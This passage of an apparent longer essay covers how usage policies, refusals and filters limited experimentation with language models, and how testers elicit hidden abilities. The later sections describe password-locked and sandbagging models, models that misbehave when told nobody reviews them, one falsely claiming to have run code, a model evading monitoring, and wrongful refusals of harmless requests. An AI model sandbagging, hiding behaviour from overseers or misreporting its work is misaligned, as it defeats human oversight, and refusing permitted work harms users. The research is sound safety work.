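This is a weaker argument for stopping people from writing outside the user's turn. A novelist who works alone with a model may be the developer, the user and the author of every document in the prompt, so the hierarchy has no conflict between sources to resolve. The better argument for a restriction in that case is that trained refusals may not carry over to raw text. None of these experiments measures how much harm the restriction prevents. Anthropic gave no reason when it ended prefill, so its decision isn't evidence of this either.

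Several harmless uses depend on writing somewhere other than the user's turn:

- A novelist can have the model continue a draft from the middle of a sentence, without an assistant's introduction.
- A company can have the model write the customer's next message, to test how its chatbot copes.
- A survey researcher can have the model finish a statement by a person with a particular background.
- A safety researcher can study how a model behaves outside its usual character, as Marks and colleagues did with the unfinished coin flip.

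An assistant can do some of this on request. The simulated users in the drift experiments were chat models playing a part, although Lu and colleagues warn that such conversations may not be fully realistic. The coin-flip test is harder to replace because it was meant to show what the model would write when it wasn't answering as the assistant.

The hierarchy can also discourage unexpected uses within an ordinary chat. Under Wallace and colleagues' definition, a car-sales assistant should treat a question about the physics of fluids as misaligned because it is off the subject. In 2020, players got a fantasy game to do arithmetic, but a game master with this training might have ignored their requests and carried on with the story. Guo and colleagues' formula would allow the arithmetic unless the developer had told the model to stay on the subject. It would still protect the developer's actual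 rules, while leaving more room for people to find uses that the developer hadn't thought of.

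## How have usage rules and refusals limited what users can try?

OpenAI began restricting what people could do with GPT-3 more than two years before it released ChatGPT. The completion interface would continue any text, but OpenAI decided who could use it, which products could go live and how much text those products could generate. The evidence from those years is mostly about rules, because neither the format nor the training limited what users could try. Trained refusals became more important after OpenAI stopped checking products before launch.

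### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 in a private beta and kept the model on its own servers, partly so that it could withdraw access from harmful applications. Researchers could apply through an academic programme, but it had tens of thousands of applicants and very few places. OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation, which put people who just wanted to see what the model could do at a disadvantage.

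Developers who were given access could experiment, but OpenAI had to approve their product before it went live. Tingiris wrote in *Exploring GPT-3* (Packt, 2021) that developers could find out whether an application would pass only by submitting it. OpenAI asked for a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and the developer's growth plans on the form, according to the book's section *Completing the pre-launch review request*. OpenAI reported more than 300 live applications and tens of thousands of developers in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). We can't infer a rejection rate from these figures, since many developers may never have meant to launch anything.

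Some rules excluded whole kinds of product. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that it didn't allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the change history in its *Usage policies* (2025). A thread on its developer forum, *Content Completer requirements library*, quotes a ban on tools that wrote more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic of the user's choice, which excluded even tools for writing a single paragraph.

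OpenAI made exceptions for some older approvals and selected partners. One developer in the thread complained of getting 147 tokens from another company's product, and another asked whether OpenAI was creating monopolies for companies that had arrived early. Some of these products may have used other companies' models for longer texts. Still, success in copywriting, which Altman recalled as the only real business built on GPT-3, may have depended partly on having permission to write at length.

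OpenAI had limited the length of outputs because it feared long pieces of propaganda. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that a pilot study of longer outputs found that the limits had "little effect on policy violations". The company had come to think that short posts, which could draw attention to misleading material, might be the greater risk. OpenAI gave no figures, but it had little reason to invent evidence against its own rule.

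Users found harmful uses of GPT-3 that OpenAI hadn't expected, just as they had found useful ones. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but the hundreds of people it caught misusing the model were also promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

Under OpenAI's earlier rules, a customer who proposed a chatbot as open-ended as ChatGPT would probably have had trouble getting it through the company's review. A reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum thread, explains that OpenAI limited chatbots to a clear business or user purpose because they might give false medical information or encourage self-harm. One developer objected that a game character posed little risk of this kind, and that a rule change had disqualified their product halfway through development. But the company's concern had some basis, since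 another developer had built a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter and found that it approved of racist slurs.

When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list that November, it published a list of banned content, including political campaigning, malware and adult material. The ban on adult material covered even uses OpenAI considered acceptable because, it said, its system couldn't reliably tell them from harmful ones. It hoped to allow more as its filters improved. In 2025 the company planned to let age-verified adults have erotic conversations, but InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* (2026) reports that it has dropped the plan.

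### The AI Dungeon filter

The dispute over AI Dungeon began because some players were using the game to produce stories about the sexual abuse of children, which almost nobody defended. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI discovered these stories in April 2021 through a new monitoring system and demanded immediate action. But Latitude, the company behind the game, says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI.

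Latitude says it then had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked adult sex and fantasy violence. It built its own. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* dates the test to 26 April and notes Latitude didn't tell players about it.

Altman said this was not one of the difficult decisions in content moderation. He was right about the rule, but the filter still had to detect which stories broke it. One player complained that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and another in which a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye before work.

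A filter for a rare kind of content can easily produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a share π of stories break the rule, that the filter catches a share s of them, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The proportion of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In an invented example, one story in a thousand breaks the rule, and the filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its flags would then be correct. Latitude would have to cut false alarms to one permitted story in a thousand for about half the flags to be correct. Filtering AI Dungeon was especially hard because so much permitted material was sexual. A player who exploited a security flaw to download stories found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000.

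The mistakes had serious consequences because Latitude initially banned some accounts automatically. Players also found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new version, but then found that OpenAI's base model had the same problem. The game could therefore produce forbidden content without a player asking for it. Latitude admits it banned some people for text they hadn't written.

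Latitude's staff also read private stories. If the filter had flagged a story correctly, they might also read the player's other stories. Latitude says it had to do this to comply with OpenAI's requirements. In May a contractor labelling data for OpenAI posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* says that OpenAI had shared some players' data without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

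Vice spoke to a player who had used the game to deal with their own experience of childhood sexual abuse, and who valued being able to pause or edit a scene. Neither company had advertised this use, and a filter could easily misclassify it as the banned content. Two such players described therapeutic uses to Vice, which is too few to estimate how common these uses were, and people had good reason not to talk about them publicly.

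Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and made a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that when a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game sent it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player, so the story could continue with slower replies.

AI Dungeon later stopped moderating unpublished single-player stories. It still tries to prevent the model from writing sexual content about children, by generating several replies and showing one that passes a filter, but players no longer risk a ban for the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly blocked 5% of replies, and its mistakes were independent, it would block three in a row once in 8,000 attempts. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same innocent detail may appear in every reply.

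### Project December

Jason Rohrer's Project December shows how a use could spread outside OpenAI's approval system. Rohrer, an independent game designer, had found that GPT-2 stayed coherent longer if he limited it to short exchanges. *The Jessica Simulation*, a 2021 newspaper story, describes how he built a chat program around this idea, then got access to GPT-3 through a borrowed login. He opened the service to the public in summer 2020 and charged $5 for an account.

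Users could talk to Rohrer's characters, including a friendly one called Samantha, or create their own from a short description and a sample of speech. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, tried two of the built-in characters and found them disappointing. The first one he made himself, Spock from *Star Trek*, was much more convincing. He then realised that nothing stopped him from simulating a real person, and used old messages from his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier, to create a character based on her. His first conversation with the simulation lasted ten hours.

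Barbeau worked out for himself that he could use GPT-3 to simulate a conversation with a dead person, though he wasn't the only one to use it this way. He had no research project or product to describe to OpenAI. The chat format didn't prevent the discovery. Rohrer told DevNews that the underlying model only completed text and that his program turned this into a conversation.

Interest in the service grew after the newspaper published Barbeau's story in July 2021, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI replied that people might make their chatbots racist or overtly sexual. It asked him to restrict the service and add an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI cut off his access to GPT-3. He briefly ran Samantha on weaker models, then shut it down.

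Rohrer said that people should be free to talk privately to a machine, and called the idea that these chatbots were dangerous "laughable". He had earlier told the newspaper that a model like GPT-3 was potentially dangerous. The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI's decision, calling the chatbot a "snake oil project" that the company had no duty to support.

Coverage of the dispute doesn't identify any user whom Project December harmed. That is weak evidence of safety, because the conversations were private and Rohrer didn't want to monitor them. OpenAI had legitimate reasons to worry about a lonely or suicidal user, and after the AI Dungeon leak, Rohrer's customers had reason to worry about who might read their conversations. A monitoring tool that detected dangerous exchanges without letting staff read the rest might have been a reasonable compromise, though a classifier in 2021 would have made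 many mistakes.

Rohrer also claimed that OpenAI was searching prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing accounts that used it. Gadgets 360 (2021) reproduces his post but does not independently confirm the claim. If he was right, the company was trying to stop people from recreating the character on their own, which goes further than refusing to support his product.

### From checking products to checking requests

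OpenAI stopped reviewing developers' applications shortly before it released ChatGPT. From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November, three weeks before the release, they didn't have to register their applications at all. OpenAI said it would instead look for violations through both automated and manual monitoring.

By then the company had other ways to control what people did. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* recommended training on human feedback to reduce unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes work on both the model and the safeguards around it, which began after the model finished training in August 2022. The controls affect an experimenter in different ways:

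| Control | Where it operates | What happens to someone with an unusual idea |
|---|---|---|
| Application review | Before a product's launch | They can try the idea but need permission to offer it to others. |
| Trained refusal | In the model's parameters | The model declines, perhaps on their first attempt. |
| Classifier | In separate software that checks the text | The software blocks a request or reply, even if the model would have answered. |
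| Usage policy | In the provider's written rules | They may be able to try the idea but break the rules by doing so. |
| Account ban | In the provider's enforcement system | They lose access for harmless uses as well. |

The change made it much easier to launch a product, but it also meant that some restrictions applied earlier, while developers were still testing ideas. An approved GPT-3 developer could experiment with what OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* called "the raw model" and then ask for permission to launch whatever worked. If the model is trained to refuse a request, the developer may never find out whether the idea works.

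Written policies still forbid many things that a model may do when asked. The October 2025 policy prohibits academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and tailored legal or medical advice without a professional's involvement. But a conversation often doesn't show whether a student will hand in the essay the model has just written. A user can therefore discover a use in a chat window without learning that it breaks the rules. Users can also give up on a permitted use because the model refuses it.

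### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers can test for wrongful refusal by giving a model harmless requests that look like harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting the refusals. They also check that the model still refuses dangerous requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals through training, but this may make models somewhat less resistant to attacks. In Guo and colleagues' work with GPT-5-Mini, the loss of resistance was small compared with the gain in helpfulness, which suggests that safety training doesn't inevitably make models refuse too much.

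A low average refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose one harmless request in a thousand is about poisons, and a model refuses half of these. These refusals would add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall refusal rate, but a toxicologist would find the model almost useless. Unplanned uses are especially likely to have this problem, because a developer can't write training examples for a harmless use that nobody has thought of.

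Test questions may also differ from what people ask. In its 2022 review, OpenAI said that existing safety benchmarks often left out context and used a different style of prompt from real users. A question about drug doses could come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger, and the right answer may depend on who is asking. Records of ordinary conversations would be more realistic, but researchers sometimes remove refused conversations before studying how people use chatbots. The records also can't include requests that people never made because they expected a refusal.

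### A safe harbour for researchers

The rules also affect people who look for faults on purpose. OpenAI's 2025 policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards. In its older sharing policy, from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI invited researchers to publish their findings without asking first, and offered some of them subsidised access to study misuse, adversarial inputs and capabilities it hadn't explored. The two policies aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI could still approve testing under the newer one. But an outsider who notices something strange now has to consider whether they could lose their account for investigating it.

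In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to give good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from legal action, and a technical one, which would protect their access. The second is needed because a company that promises not to sue can still suspend an account. The threat of suspension deters honest researchers more than malicious users, so the current rules may discourage the people most likely to report a fault.

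A company can't easily tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's, since the text may be identical. Longpre and colleagues suggested that reviewers could approve exemptions in advance, or at least examine a case after an unfair suspension. Advance approval leaves the company with less uncertainty but works badly for accidental discoveries, because nobody can apply to study a fault they haven't noticed yet. A fair appeal would help more in those cases.

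About 350 researchers signed an open letter that asked for basic protections and fairer access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre criticised the lack of explanation or proper process after companies suspended researchers' accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers, pointing out that Congress already encouraged protections for computer security researchers.

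Companies have done much less than the proposal asked. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policies wrongly, but this is a general procedure that doesn't guarantee researchers continued access.

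In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard agreement for AI research. Organisations can use it to authorise good-faith testing and offer researchers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it builds on a US Justice Department policy, adopted four years earlier, of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. It also covers AI safety research and unintended behaviour. The agreement makes it easier for willing companies to offer protection, but it doesn't protect researchers testing models from companies that haven't adopted it. Legal protection alone also doesn't prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

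### Open, graded or closed access?

OpenAI has used graded access, giving some people fewer restrictions than others, since 2020 through its academic programme, exceptions to the length limit and small pilots of long-form writing. It is extending this approach to cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in September 2026. The public model refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans less restrictive safeguards for selected users through a programme called Daybreak.

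This has an advantage in cybersecurity, where someone defending a network may need the same information as someone attacking it, so the same rule for everyone would either hamper the defender or help the attacker. The drawback is that the company decides who counts as a defender. Large firms with lawyers and established security teams will find it easier to prove their good intentions than a student or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software. The GPT-3 developers who complained about other companies' exceptions had much the same objection.

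A provider can also vary access by request instead of by person. AI Dungeon did this when it sent flagged requests to a different model, and Anthropic has a similar provision under which a substitute model can finish a blocked reply. Users don't have to prove who they are, and after a false alarm they get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But the filter fails if the substitute is capable enough to help with a dangerous request.

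Supporters of open models can point to both disputes from 2021. If Latitude and Rohrer had been able to run GPT-3 themselves, OpenAI couldn't have ended their access or required them to monitor private conversations. Critics usually reply that nobody can recall an open model after discovering a harmful use. OpenAI also learned about the medical spam and the racist role-play because the requests passed through its servers, and the publisher of a downloadable model wouldn't have seen them.

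The argument for keeping a model closed is strongest when one successful misuse could do great damage before anyone noticed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's initial decision not to release GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. The company now prefers to release models in stages and learn from each one. Its experience with the length limit supports this approach, since it learned that the limit did little only by letting some customers exceed it. But staged release helps only if early mistakes are small enough to correct, which was a safer assumption for a model that wrote blog posts than for one that can carry out cyberattacks.

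It therefore makes sense to restrict some uses more strictly than others. Strict vetting is easier to justify for advanced cyber tools than for fiction or conversation, where the harm is usually more limited and the useful applications are harder to predict. Barbeau needed a cheap account and permission to experiment. He couldn't have written a convincing application to OpenAI in September 2020 because he didn't yet know what he wanted to do.

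## Can tests on a chat model show what the model is able to do?

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and use the results to decide which safeguards the models need. Success in these tests is fairly easy to interpret, but failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester wrote a poor prompt, that post-training made the model decline or hold back, or that a filter intervened.

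Gwern stated the general principle in his essay on GPT-3, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". One success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the prompts and settings the tester tried didn't work, and another prompt might. He compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace by accident. In one of his examples, GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's paper on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%.

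A single success doesn't prove that a model has an ability, since it may be luck or the prompt may have given the answer away. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options gets about a quarter of them right, but it would get ten in a row right only about once in a million tries.

Testers can also collect some evidence that an ability is absent. Gwern gave GPT-3 more and more examples of a parity task, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, and the probabilities it gave the two answers stayed almost exactly at 50:50. This is stronger evidence than a run of wrong answers, because even slight learning should have moved the probabilities. But he needed access to the log probabilities, and the result applies only to that way of presenting the task.

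### How many failures are enough?

The arithmetic behind pass@k also gives the chance that a test misses an ability. If a model shows the ability with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it doesn't show it in any of n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

If a model shows an ability in 1% of attempts, a tester has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 attempts and about a 5% chance of missing it in 300. A tester who sees 300 failures in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%, but only for the prompts and settings tested.

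The choice of prompts can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose one prompt in 50 draws out an ability every time and the others never do. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it 100 times has a 98% chance of missing the ability, while a tester who picks 100 prompts at random and runs each once has a 13% chance of missing it.

If the interface excludes every prompt that would reveal an ability, more attempts won't help. For example, a tester who can't prefill the start of a model's reply can't find out how the model would continue from it.

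Because of diversity collapse, a chat model's attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can greatly overstate how thorough a test was.

Users also make far more attempts than testers do. If an ability appears once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 3,000 attempts has a 97% chance of missing it. Ten million user requests of the same kind would produce about 100 examples, though someone would still have to notice them.

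### Should companies test base models too?

Some alignment researchers have urged companies to run their tests on base models as well as on chat models, because they worry that post-training can hide an ability without removing it. A company might, for example, train a chess program to be an enjoyable opponent by rewarding close games and penalizing wins. The program's rating would be low, but it would have to understand chess well to give players of every level a close game, and the training might even have increased its ability.

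The other argument for base models is that if an ability comes mainly from pretraining, it should show most clearly in text that resembles the pretraining data, such as a game record for chess.

Critics of the proposal reply that companies want their models to be good at software, mathematics and long tasks, so post-training usually strengthens these abilities. It is more likely to hide abilities in areas such as bioweapons and cybercrime, where a model may refuse or make little effort. A base model may also do badly there because it doesn't reliably follow instructions. The critics would rather test a helpful-only model, or train a model further to do as well as it can on the task.

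The main evidence for their view is METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a faulty server and answering science questions using a browser. A simple program ran each model's commands and returned the results, which the model used to choose its next step. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

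The GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 chat version succeeded on 30% (±6 points). METR got about as large an improvement by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. The same simple program ran both versions, so the gap mostly reflects training, although METR added a demonstration of an agent at work to the base model's prompt.

The 5% figure probably underestimates what the base model could do. METR spent only a day or two on prompting it, and acknowledged that more work would probably narrow the gap. The choice of tasks may also have favoured the chat models, because METR kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of them. But base models would need a very large improvement from prompting to become the better test of this kind of work.

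METR's other comparisons support Gwern's principle. Two widely used agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain's ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple program with the same model. A tester who had used only AutoGPT or ReAct would have underestimated the model, even with no refusal or hidden ability.

Later results suggest that testing base models is more informative for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models' scores with the best scores that post-trained models reach for the same amount of pretraining computation. Base models came close to those scores on tests of knowledge, but fell well below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. A base model's poor score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do after further training.

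*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested base models and their post-trained versions in the same format. Both judged whether items met various criteria by continuing a plain text with six worked examples. The base models didn't recover anything that their post-trained versions couldn't, though at 32 billion parameters the post-trained model did worse than its base model in this format.

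Some evidence also suggests that ordinary post-training can leave an ability partly unused. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that draws out a pretrained model's judgements without human labels. One task was to guess the gender of a blog's author, which pretrained models can do much better than people. Commercial post-training didn't make full use of this ability, and neither did prompts containing human labels, which were often wrong. But the method did no better than chance when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no information about this preference.

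The critics seem to be right about software and long tasks, where a base model may fail only because it can't stay on the task. Base models are more useful for checking abilities close to reading and continuing text, such as inferring an author's identity.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids trained refusals, but the model has still learned the assistant's style and usually works through a chat template. If the chat format or the rest of post-training makes an ability less likely to appear, the helpful-only model may not show it either. Some researchers are also uneasy about having a capable model that will help with anything, even inside a company.

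### How researchers test for hidden abilities

It is hard to measure how well testers find a model's hidden abilities, because nobody knows which ones they missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

They distinguished between exhibiting and possessing an ability. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical examples of a task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers. A prompt that tells the model to translate as a professional would is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies much of the ability. A tester who doesn't know a prompt that works won't see the ability.

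The researchers hid a model's ability by training it on examples that gave good answers when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to imitate a model with 1 billion when the password was missing. A tester without the password would see only the weaker performance.

The researchers then trained the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

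More surprisingly, examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from subjects the researchers hadn't locked were not very effective. The model also underperformed on those subjects, because the lock had spread to them.

The quality of the examples mattered too. Examples answered by a weaker model, Llama 7B, often recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing the most capable models, because people may not be able to write correct examples for tasks the model does better than they do.

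If testers can recognise a correct answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the researchers had the model produce 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked badly for mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found a correct solution.

The method can reward only answers that the model produces, which helps to explain this result. If a locked model solves 1% of problems, a round of 640 attempts will contain about six correct solutions to learn from. If it solves only one in a million, the chance of getting even one correct solution across all 50 rounds is just 3%, assuming that the rate doesn't improve.

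Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained each one to do the task well when it saw the password. They partly tested this by training small models that had the lock from the beginning. These took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

### Finding models that underperform

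A tester with a real model wouldn't know whether it had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included this uncertainty in its experiment. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they saw a password. The blue team had to work out which two.

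The red team also gave the models harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make the honest models look suspicious. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It missed one of the underperforming models and suspected all three honest ones.

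In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in the underperforming models. But training sometimes improved an honest model as well, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been concealing its ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

A company deciding on safeguards may not need to know whether a model was concealing its ability or simply hadn't understood the test. If one example raises the model's score from 40% to 70%, the company should plan for a model that can score 70% in either case.

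Training a model not to refuse didn't remove the underperformance, so a helpful-only model could still give deliberately poor answers. Correct examples from tests on which the model was doing its best didn't help either. To test a dangerous ability thoroughly, testers may therefore have to write or obtain correct answers to dangerous problems.

The game used models deliberately trained to underperform, all built from a single Llama model. Accidental underperformance might be easier to detect, and a model that reasoned about the test might resist the training. There were also too few models to estimate a detection rate reliably.

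Training on correct examples was still a standard method in late 2026. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely used approach and a strong one, though the paper itself tries to recover hidden abilities by changing parts of a model's internal processing.

### Testing for hidden behaviour

Researchers have also used training to look for behaviour that appears only in rare situations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five models that misbehaved only when the system message indicated that nobody would review the answers. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another failed to warn about clear risks.

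The testers first tried five prefill attacks, in which they wrote the start of the model's reply, and five prompts that gave the model a character other than the assistant. Each produced 100 answers per model. The models with hidden behaviour misbehaved no more often than similar models without it. Prefill gives testers more prompts to try, but they still have to find one that works.

Kane and colleagues then trained a small, random share of each model's parameters on obvious examples of the behaviour. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it widely after less training than one that didn't. They measured this with the ratio

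R = (score after training a share p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them).

The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, although Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. When they trained 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code, 0 for angry outbursts and 0 for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered the false claims, but none for the other two behaviours.

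These experiments concern tendencies rather than abilities, since a chat model can clearly write an angry message. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. But the method could help a tester who suspects a particular behaviour and doesn't know what triggers it.

### Does the training reveal an ability or teach it?

If a model passes a test only after further training, a critic can object that the training taught it the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits an ability if it makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it extends what the model can do. Supervised examples and reinforcement learning could each do either.

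The amount of training needed to bring out an ability helps show whether the model already had it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully trained one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, enough for about 200 letters of plain text. That is far too little for the rules and methods of a difficult subject, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

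*Bits That Count* applies a similar idea to the training data by measuring how much generally useful information a model learns from it. If the model already has an ability, a few bits from one example can produce much of its best performance, while teaching it a new ability takes more information.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that there may be no single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because the result depends on what the base model could already do.

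The distinction matters most when outsiders can send prompts but can't train the model, because they then can't use a skill that requires thousands of training examples. If they can download the parameters, they can do the training themselves, so a safety test should include what a capable group could teach the model at a plausible cost.

### Looking for abilities that nobody has listed

All these methods require testers to have some idea of what to look for, so testers can't use them to find an ability that nobody has thought of. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models could program, and Kane and colleagues began with examples of the behaviour they suspected.

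Some researchers therefore argue for more open-ended exploration, in which people spend a long time with a model, give it many kinds of text and record whatever seems surprising. They compare this to the work of Jane Goodall, who observed wild chimpanzees for years without limiting herself to behaviours chosen in advance. Controlled experiments are more reliable for answering particular questions, but they record much less of what an animal or a model does.

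The stories about GPT-4's base model recognising authors came from this kind of use. A standard test suite probably wouldn't reveal this ability, because it tests a post-trained model on specified tasks. If a model adds an author's name to a draft when nobody asked for one, a grader may even count it as a mistake.

One objection is that such discoveries have little to do with serious danger, since a model that guesses who wrote a blog post is much less worrying than one that can break into a bank. Another is that people who understand language models shouldn't find the guess very surprising, because inferring who might have written a text helps a model predict it.

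Supporters of exploration reply that a model may be able to cause the same harm in several ways. A phishing test that checks whether a model can build a convincing fake website, for instance, could miss a model that links someone's public writing to their private account and uses what it finds there to gain their trust. Exploration can also help people predict what future models will do, even if an ability is still too weak to cause harm.

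This is a good argument for some exploration, but it doesn't establish how much a company should do or when it should stop. Anecdotes also tend to omit failures, as they did with GPT-3. A sensible approach would be to explore for possible abilities and then measure them in controlled tests. The exploration should include completion formats where possible, because a chat interface excludes some situations where an unexpected ability might appear.

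### What companies and outside testers examine

Companies now often release a new model with a system card that describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A failure on a test can mean different things depending on which version of the model was tested.

| Version | What the test is good for | What a failure may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product with its filters | Estimating what ordinary users can do | Abilities behind filters and refusals |
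| Helpful-only model | Testing requests that the public model would refuse | Deliberately poor answers, and abilities that appear in another format |
| Base model | Finding abilities close to ordinary reading and writing | Abilities that depend on following instructions or working for a long time |
| Model with further training on the task | Estimating what someone with control of the model could achieve | Abilities for which testers have neither good examples nor a way to recognise success |

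According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some with broad safety training, some that were helpful-only, and the final release candidate. Comparing these versions can show when an ability appeared or disappeared. But the helpful-only versions had gone through other post-training, so testing them isn't the same as testing the base model.

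More recently, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The public version refused, so testers learned almost nothing about its ability. The helpful-only version tried but remained well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. This failure is much more informative, though testers might still find a better method.

Filters can make results even more misleading. When Anthropic's cyber classifiers detect certain requests to Claude Fable 5, they pass the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5, which appears in the same system card, scored far higher. Someone who tested only the public product would mostly have measured the older model. Such a test may show what a customer can do, but it wouldn't show how dangerous the model would be if its parameters were stolen.

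Companies also check whether their models deliberately underperform on tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a description of one such check, in which Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, including some from a helpful-only version of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. This should catch obvious problems, but it is weaker evidence against subtle underperformance. In the auditing game, the red team fooled people reading transcripts by training its models to imitate a weaker one.

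OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when it was pushed to evade monitoring. The result doesn't show that Astra does this on its own initiative, but it means that tests of models like Astra shouldn't depend entirely on reading their answers and reasoning.

Government institutes and private companies test some models too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists biological and cyber tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the UK institute also tested that model and found it broadly similar to Mythos 5 on cyber tasks but modestly worse.

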